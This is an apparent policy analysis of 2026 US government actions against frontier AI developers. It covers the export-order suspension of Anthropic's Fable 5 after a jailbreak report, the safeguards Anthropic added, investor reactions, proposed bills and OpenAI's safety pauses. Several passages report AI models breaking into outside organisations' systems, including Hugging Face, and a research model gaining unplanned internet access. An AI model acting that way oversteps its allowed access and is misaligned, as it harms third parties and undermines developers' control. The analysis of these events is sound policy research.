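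Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and the government learned of it. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells competing models. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all users and kept selling its older ones.

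The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' models could find the same software bugs. Roytburg reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) that dozens of security executives had signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for any model that can write secure code. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the company had refused to fix the problem. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns.

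On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. The department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers worldwide could use it again the next day.

### How an order about foreigners stopped all use

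The United States had no law for banning an AI model, so the government used export control, which requires a licence before foreigners can receive a good or technology or get access to it. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China but had never sent one this broad. The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that they don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence decisions require.

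American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's nationality, wherever they were. Because it had no reliable way to check this in real time, it could comply only by cutting off access for everyone.

A developer that could check its users' nationality would have lost only the foreign ones. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need such checks. The checks would be a sensible investment for a company that expects another order, but they would not make its models safer.

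The legal basis was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department cited two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and the department had never used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

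A company that expects to win in court has less reason to fear a threat, but only if it can wait for the ruling. Anthropic complied at once and sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

The order also restricted development more than a ban using California's definition of deployment would have, because that definition excludes in-house use. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the company's researchers could not lawfully use its best model for two weeks.

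### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly relented. OpenAI had given the government the names of its partners, and called the arrangement a short-term step.

Ten days earlier, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum had told Roytburg that the order could have a "chilling effect", because OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI did hold back, but the government had directly asked it to, and it might have agreed even without seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

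It had reason to think refusing would be risky. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the June executive order. The scheme is formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses could face an export order.

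OpenAI's case comes closer than Anthropic's to showing the effect of a threat alone, because the government issued no order against OpenAI. The threat delayed sales of a finished model by some weeks, and there is no evidence that OpenAI changed its spending on research or safety.

The threat is also more believable than the one American carmakers faced in the 1970s, because Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor the same evening. The government could also reverse the order within days if it proved mistaken.

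### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did and promised in return for the model's release. Some of its safety work predated the order, so the table shows that work separately.

| Area | Before 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Blocked more borderline requests than for any earlier model | A new filter aimed at the reported technique |
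| Staff | Twice as many people working on safeguards | A team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock; teams for joint work with the government |
| Government testing | Nearly two years of testing before releases | Wider early access to models and their safeguards; staff and computing power for the testers |
| Shared standards | None for jailbreaks | A draft scale of severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others |
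| Customer data | Kept for 30 days, to investigate misuse | No change announced |

The most concrete result is the new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the exchange between a user and the model and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic trained it with the government's help and reports that, in more than 99% of cases, it stops the technique Amazon found. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

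The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic does not give a rate, but even a small one matters because attackers are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day and 100 of them come from people using the technique. A filter that stops 99 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would reject about 5,000 ordinary users' requests each day. This would disrupt customers' work, and Anthropic would lose revenue if they left.

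Accounts of the flaw differ, so it is unclear how much safety the filter added. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own smallest model and a Chinese one, and found that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. If so, the filter blocked only one of many ways to get that result. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The department has not published an assessment suggesting that the flaw was more serious, though Kessler insisted that it had done its own evaluation of the risk.

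The other measures are harder to quantify. The round-the-clock team monitors the channels for reporting jailbreaks, which should shorten the time between a report and a fix. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so that outside researchers could submit findings. It promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research but did not say how much.

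Early access for government testers extended an existing practice. American officials and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours in total. The government still suspended the model three days after launch.

The severity scale could matter most in the long run, because it addresses a gap that made the order so hard to predict. Nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. The draft asks four things about each one:

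- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could find it.

A developer that knew the score at which the government would step in could spend money on staying below it. But the government had not adopted the scale when Anthropic announced it, and the companies drafting it would themselves be judged by it. By Anthropic's own assessment, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, so the government might well have issued no order in June if it had been using the scale.

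### The staff who moved before the order

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from other teams. This was the largest shift of staff toward safety in the episode, and the order can't have caused it.

The expectation of a rule might have led Anthropic to double the staff on its safety work. Anthropic says it worked with officials on the executive order for ten weeks up to 30 June, so the talks began in late April, before the staff moved. Reports of a possible government veto over new models came in May. Anthropic's simpler explanation is that the model's hacking ability made it attractive to criminals, but the company still wanted to sell it widely. Both explanations could be true, and either way, a comparison of Anthropic's safety work before and after 12 June would miss the staff increase.

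The launch also shows that a developer may accept commercial costs for safety without being ordered to. Fable 5 refused so many harmless requests that users complained, and the 30-day data retention rule put off some business customers.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In late May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June, eleven days before the order, it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO).

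Early commentary was pessimistic. Fortune (2026) suggested on 13 June that investors might doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models. Linthicum expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later, and thought foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries. Olek Skwarczek of the research firm Multiples.vc told Oninvest that an order the government soon reversed would have little effect, but permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk.

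Traders reacted less strongly than commentators. A contract for betting on Anthropic's value before its shares went on sale fell by 3.7%, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. For a company worth $965 billion, that would be a loss of about $36 billion. But only $8.6 million was staked on the contract, so a few traders could have moved the price. The drop is therefore much weaker evidence than the share prices that Golec and colleagues used to study the Clinton health plan.

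FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives a more careful estimate. The firm had forecast Anthropic's finances before the order and repeated the forecast on 18 June, while the models were still offline.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely timing of the IPO (median) | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
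| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Market value 90 days after the IPO (median) | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value in a bad case (one chance in ten of doing worse) | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The middle of the forecast hardly moved, and FutureSearch attributed the slight rise in value to the rocket company SpaceX, whose own IPO that month went well. The bad outcomes became worse and more likely. After the government lifted the order, the bad-case value recovered to about $720 billion, regaining three-quarters of the loss. These are one forecaster's judgements, including what counted as an effect of the order. Still, one would expect this pattern from a threat that investors consider unlikely but very costly.

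### Funding after the models returned

Anthropic had no trouble raising money afterwards. In August it was close to arranging a credit line larger than the roughly $10 billion it had sought (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that large investors had placed orders for about $400 billion of shares. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock privately.

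Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale came to 1.127 billion shares after the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Together with the private sale, it totaled about $119.5 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

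The headline valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 55% above May's, but part of that increase is the new money. The share price rose 41%, which better reflects how much investors' opinion of the company had changed.

Spending on computing did not shrink either. By October, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing contracts and held $131 billion in cash, according to newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share-offering documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Some of those contracts must predate June. Anthropic had also released another model, Opus 5, and there is no sign that it paused training because of the order.

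Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Sales were $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, which Mowshowitz considered weak by the company's standards. He blamed the 30-day data rule, disappointing Opus models and a strong competitor from OpenAI, and mentioned claims that demand dips in summer. The suspension fell entirely within the second quarter, so sales lost during those 18 days can't explain the slowdown and, if anything, would have made third-quarter growth look better. The stricter filter may have contributed, since it stayed in place.

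### Why the boom hides the effect

Anthropic's value more than doubled in the three and a half months before the order. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings. Estimating what the order cost investors requires assuming how fast the company would have grown without it, and small changes in that assumption can turn an estimated loss into a gain. The share price rose 41% between May and November. If it would otherwise have risen 60%, the order and everything else that went wrong cost investors about 12%. If it would have risen 30%, the share price ended up about 8% higher than expected.

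Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, the most similar company, doesn't help much because the government also restricted OpenAI's release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. A naive difference-in-differences comparison could therefore make the ban on Anthropic's best model look beneficial to the company.

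Anthropic's IPO achieved three-quarters of the $2 trillion target given in earlier reports, but by then investors had many worries besides the suspension. When the offering opened in November, they were concerned about heavy spending and debt as well as regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections had raised fears of tighter control over data centres. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that regulation was not "a hurdle, per se", and that computing power and energy were bigger ones.

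Anthropic's prospectus cited the June order and warned at length that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that the lawyers thought a repeat was possible but reveals little about how likely managers thought it was. Investors read the warning and paid more than the advertised price.

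The 18-day ban, which the government lifted after Anthropic made a fix, did not visibly reduce the amount invested in the company, whose sales were growing rapidly. This case doesn't show how investment would respond to a year-long ban or one with no clear conditions for lifting it.

### What the government got for its order

On one view, the order worked very well. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove, and considered the flaw minor. Within 18 days of losing the right to sell the model, it built a filter, set up a monitoring team, promised wider access for government testers and started work on a common standard. By comparison, the carmakers of the 1970s asked for more time even though they already had years.

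Much of the threat's force came from Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, so its total sales over 18 days would have been $2.3 billion. The suspension probably cost it a fraction of that, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could use older models. The share offering, which depended on settling the dispute, eventually raised about fifty times as much. Semafor observed that a company could hardly sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion with a key product off the market.

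Anthropic responded to the February boycott by suing and keeping its restrictions on military use, and government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). It changed its behaviour only in June, when it lost the right to serve anyone. The demands also differed, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the models and the Commerce Department wanted more. Anthropic has long said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so giving way in June conflicted less with its principles.

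The less flattering view is that the government got a narrow fix and some goodwill but taught a bad lesson. The order was about foreign access, but Anthropic added no nationality check before the government lifted it. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear how the company had met the department's concerns about foreign access. The letter had not explained the security problem in detail, so Anthropic had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the government. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg that nothing about the decision was open or public.

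The suspension may weaken the incentive to spend on safety before a launch. In the model in the first section, a firm spends on safety because each dollar makes a ban less likely. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff, let the government test the product and accepted complaints about blocked requests, but its AI model was still suspended within three days. It had said at launch that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak can trigger an order, extra safety spending hardly lowers the risk of a ban, and a developer may do better to spend on its relations with officials. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly concludes that until Congress acts, the government can suspend a developer's main product with little warning.

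The problem is worse because the complaint came from another company. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, and some reports say it told Anthropic first. But when a company can get another's product taken off the market by reporting it, every developer has a reason to look for flaws in its competitors' models. That could uncover real dangers but also produce alarms timed to hurt a rival.

There is less evidence that Anthropic learned from the order to manage politics. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was already backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy, and that it told investors it expected to continue. The company also warned them that officials might enforce rules against it that they did not apply to its rivals. A company that kept quiet to please the White House would be better evidence for the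 lesson.

The first view explains the filter, since Anthropic probably would not have built it so soon for a flaw it thought harmless. It explains the promises less well, because several extended work already under way and none came with a budget. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it spent more on safety in the second half of 2026 than it had planned, and moving staff before the launch may have mattered more than anything it did under pressure.

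Much of the harm to incentives came from how the government acted, and a law could prevent it. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The White House has since signed a voluntary accord with the leading developers, and bills now before Congress would give the government a standing power to block model releases.

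## US proposals to approve or ban frontier models, and developers' safety effort

Since the June suspension, an American AI developer can lose the right to sell a model in two ways. The government can reuse the export powers it used against Anthropic, or Congress can pass a law that lets a regulator block models. Developers tightened their safety rules in the second half of 2026. These threats may have contributed, but in the same months the developers' models broke into other organisations' systems, which gave developers a separate reason to be careful.

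### The executive order and the accord

President Trump's order of 2 June, which set up the scheme for early government access to new models, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and expected courts to stop any attempt. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this action made the scheme voluntary in name only.

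The administration reportedly finished the scheme's rules in early August but has not published them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the scheme covers, who may see the rules, and whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are really one analysis.)

The threat is conditional, because a developer that cooperates can sell its model, and it is credible, because the government has already carried it out once. A developer knows that refusing early access is risky but can't look up how safe a model has to be, so it has a clearer reason to cooperate than to make its models safer.

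The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The omission could in principle reward a developer for publishing a model's weights, the one kind of release that a government can't reverse.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and includes no ban. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company that missed the deadline would break no law, but it would disappoint an administration that can issue export orders.

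### The bills in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with standing power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and mildest of the proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

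Readers disagreed about how far the July bill went. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that it let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The newsletter Policy Gradients described a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Both may be right if a developer could release a model without permission and the government could suspend it afterwards. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, but it has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

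Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval for advanced models and rely on independent organisations to test each one.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The later discussion draft would place government testers inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. Testing before internal use closes a gap in the simple model at the start, where a firm spent less on safety if it could still earn money from using a banned product internally.

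The draft bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capability or how much the company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A company could not avoid such a limit by spending more on safety, so this part of the bill is close to an unconditional threat.

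Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after passage, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could therefore stop a model before writing the standards companies would have to meet to avoid it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would leave developers no way to comply except by not building the technology. *Reason* magazine reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

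| Measure | Power over models | How a developer avoids a ban | Status in early December 2026 | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | None in its text, but export orders back it up | Give early access and accept requests to limit a release | In force, rules unpublished | High |
| White House accord | None | – | Signed, auditors due by 31 December | No ban to believe in |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models | Keep the model's risks down, without binding federal standards to follow | House bill | Low to moderate |
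| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Pass an outside evaluation | Senate bill, days old | Low to moderate |
| SAFE AI Act | Block release, halt models in an emergency, limit growth in capability | Meet government standards, except for the growth limits | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Low to moderate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw whole classes of system | Do not build them | Introduced in both chambers | Very low |

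The last column is a judgement, since developers don't publish the odds they give each measure. Congress's record is a reason to set those odds low. In mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but the president could veto a bill.

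A developer has more reason to care about whether any of the bills passes than about which one does. Suppose it gives each of the three main bills a 10% chance of passing. Congress is unlikely to pass more than one, so the chance that the government gets the power to block a model is about 30%. If the developer also thinks the government would use that power half the time when an AI model failed the condition, its *c* in the earlier model is 0.15. That is just above the level at which the example firm starts to spend on safety, so the firm would spend about $90 million, compared with nothing if it considered only one bill.

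There is some evidence that developers' expectations changed in June. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, with some in it wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. This reaction suggests that companies had not expected the order.

### What developers disclose about safety spending

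If the threats worked, safety spending should have risen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish yearly totals for this spending, and the figures they have released measure different things.

| Date | Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% | Share of the computing power it had secured by then, promised over four years for controlling superhuman AI |
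| May 2024 | Anthropic | 8% | Share of employees in security-related work |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Up 37% in the year so far | Size of its main team on extreme risks, without a headcount |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Nearly 5% | Share of the cost of answering users that goes to safety filters, for some models |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | 20% | Extra computing for monitoring, relative to the computing that runs the monitored models |

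OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best known of these, and OpenAI didn't keep it. The company gave the task to a new "superalignment" team, which it dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders had resigned. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported that month that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and none that it added later. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, has since put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025, so the pledged amount would be roughly 2% of the 2025 capacity.

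The 20% figure from August 2026 is unrelated to that pledge. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring raises computing overhead by 20% during development, which might suggest a fifth of the whole computing budget. SmarterX, an AI marketing firm, gives the narrower definition in the table. If the monitored models used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take 2% of the total.

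The two Anthropic percentages come from the company's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* and from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Security staff mostly guard against theft, which matters for safety if a stolen model is dangerous, but any company with valuable secrets would employ them. The DeepMind figure comes from a 2024 summary of the team's work by Rohin Shah and colleagues. It measures growth in staff, but DeepMind as a whole may have grown just as fast.

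A hypothetical developer's safety share could be anywhere from 1% to 15.5% of its computing budget, depending on what it counts as safety. The developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, including $5 billion to answer users and $1 billion to run models that it monitors closely. Research on keeping AI under control takes $100 million, or 1% of the total. Monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the closely monitored models ($200 million), and filters add 5% to the cost of answering users ($250 million). Counting both raises the share to 5.5%. The developer also spends $1 billion training its models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. Counting that too raises the share to 15.5%. A developer that wanted to look responsible would choose the broadest definition, and it could report a higher share every year without doing any more work on control.

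### The 2026 pauses and the calls for pacing

Developers' actions are better documented than their spending. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

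Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. TechSpot reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. The company also suspended research in which its best models could run code or reach the internet, and later resumed some of that work under tighter controls.

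OpenAI paused work a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Since then, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training has had no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company now writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

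Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic did not pause. In August it said that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

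In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing. SmarterX describes it less carefully as a statement to slow down, but it did not commit any company to slow its training. OpenAI has since said it will push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and will work on industry standards "with or without government support". On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

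### What moved the developers

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than the threat of a ban does. The first pause came after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, and another lapse led directly to the second. Both pauses dealt with what models do inside the company during training and testing, whereas the June order dealt with who could use a finished model. The SAFE AI Act, which would regulate internal use, did not appear until three months after the first pause.

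Incidents alone don't explain why only OpenAI paused. An Anthropic model had also broken into outside organisations, and both companies faced the same government. They must have differed in some other way, such as how their models behaved, how good their safeguards were, or how their managers judged the danger. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's models were better aligned or the company was more confident.

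Fear of a ban is the likeliest cause of a different decision, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

Laws already in force have probably also had some influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process for complying with both California's law and the EU's AI Act, and it covers some internal uses of models. European officials gained their enforcement powers sixteen days before the August pause. OpenAI could also face a claim for damages over the model that broke into Hugging Face, but no public evidence shows that this affected its decisions.

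Customers seem to have mattered least. Most experience safety work as delays or refused requests, and users had complained about Claude Fable 5's refusals. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek. Some large customers surely want assurance that a model won't attack other companies' systems, but they would ask for that in private contracts.

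Staff pressure and sincere belief are hard to tell apart because the people who run the companies also signed the July statement. Staff do have some power, as the superalignment team's leaders showed by resigning in 2024. A pause is better evidence of conviction than a statement because the company gives something up. The direct cost may be small, however. At a discount rate of 10%, receiving $10 billion two weeks late costs a company about $37 million. The larger risk is losing ground to competitors. OpenAI had prepared for that by reserving the right, in its 2025 safety framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

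### Regulating oneself to prevent a law

A company can also tighten its own rules because it fears a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models when this is profitable. In the model, people who want a law have to pay to organise and lobby for it, but firms can first improve their behaviour voluntarily. If they improve enough, the remaining gain from a law is smaller than the cost of campaigning for it, so nobody campaigns.

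Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. If firms voluntarily provide $70 million of the benefit, a campaign would gain the public only the remaining $30 million, which is what it would cost. The public ends up with a net $70 million with or without the law, and the firms avoid the last and usually most expensive part of it. Now suppose a scandal makes organising easier, so that a campaign costs only $10 million. The firms then have to provide $90 million of the benefit to prevent the law. Firms should therefore regulate themselves more as the threat of a law grows.

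Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how easily residents could organise. Firms cut their releases more in states where membership was higher. This supports the theory, but residents who join conservation groups may also be greener customers and employees, so the threat of a law may not fully explain the larger cuts. The same problem arises with AI developers.

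Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would also override some state laws.

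These thresholds are almost the same as those in the July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but that bill used the word "material" where Anthropic's draft used "imminent". The difference matters because few people could show before a model's release that it was about to kill 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and could forestall stronger rules later. In the simple model, a high bar also weakens the incentive to spend on safety, because a company whose model is nowhere near causing an imminent disaster gains nothing by making it safer.

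Anthropic had a reason to want a high bar, because it had lost its best models for 18 days over a flaw it considered minor. It said the draft set out proposals it had been promoting openly since June. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it promised to revise the text after the criticism.

The companies do not seem to be trying to prevent all regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", and OpenAI supported four California bills. If the companies hoped to discourage legislation in Congress, they failed, and lawmakers used their disclosures to argue for new laws. The Office of Rep. Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident in support of a bill requiring a kill switch for AI systems, and Representative Whitesides's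 office describes another bill as a direct response to the Pacing the Frontier statement. The bills also became stricter between July and December, while OpenAI was tightening its own rules.

The companies may instead want to influence which law they get. A federal law with a clear and narrow trigger would suit them better than unpublished rules backed by export orders, or different rules in every state. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that combined a power to block models with an override of state laws, so negotiators have at least considered such a trade. DuPont similarly preferred an international treaty to strict American rules on CFCs.

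### Data that would separate the causes

Researchers would first need monthly figures for safety spending, under a fixed definition that excludes work done mainly to make a model easier to sell. The figures would have to start before April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and officials began to take an interest. The outside auditors whom developers must hire by 31 December could collect the figures if the government asked them to and published the results.

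With that series, researchers could look for dates on which the threat of a ban changed but the danger from the models did not. For example, a court ruling against the June export order would make another suspension less likely without making any model safer. If developers then cut their safety spending, as DuPont did around 1981, fear of a ban had been part of the reason for that spending. A jump in spending only after incidents would suggest that the threat of a ban had mattered less, but it would not settle the question, because incidents also make laws more likely, as the kill-switch bill shows.

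The federal scheme leaves out open-weight models, so researchers could also compare changes in spending at developers that publish their weights with changes at those that don't. But the two groups differ in other ways, and developers of open models may expect the rules to cover them soon.

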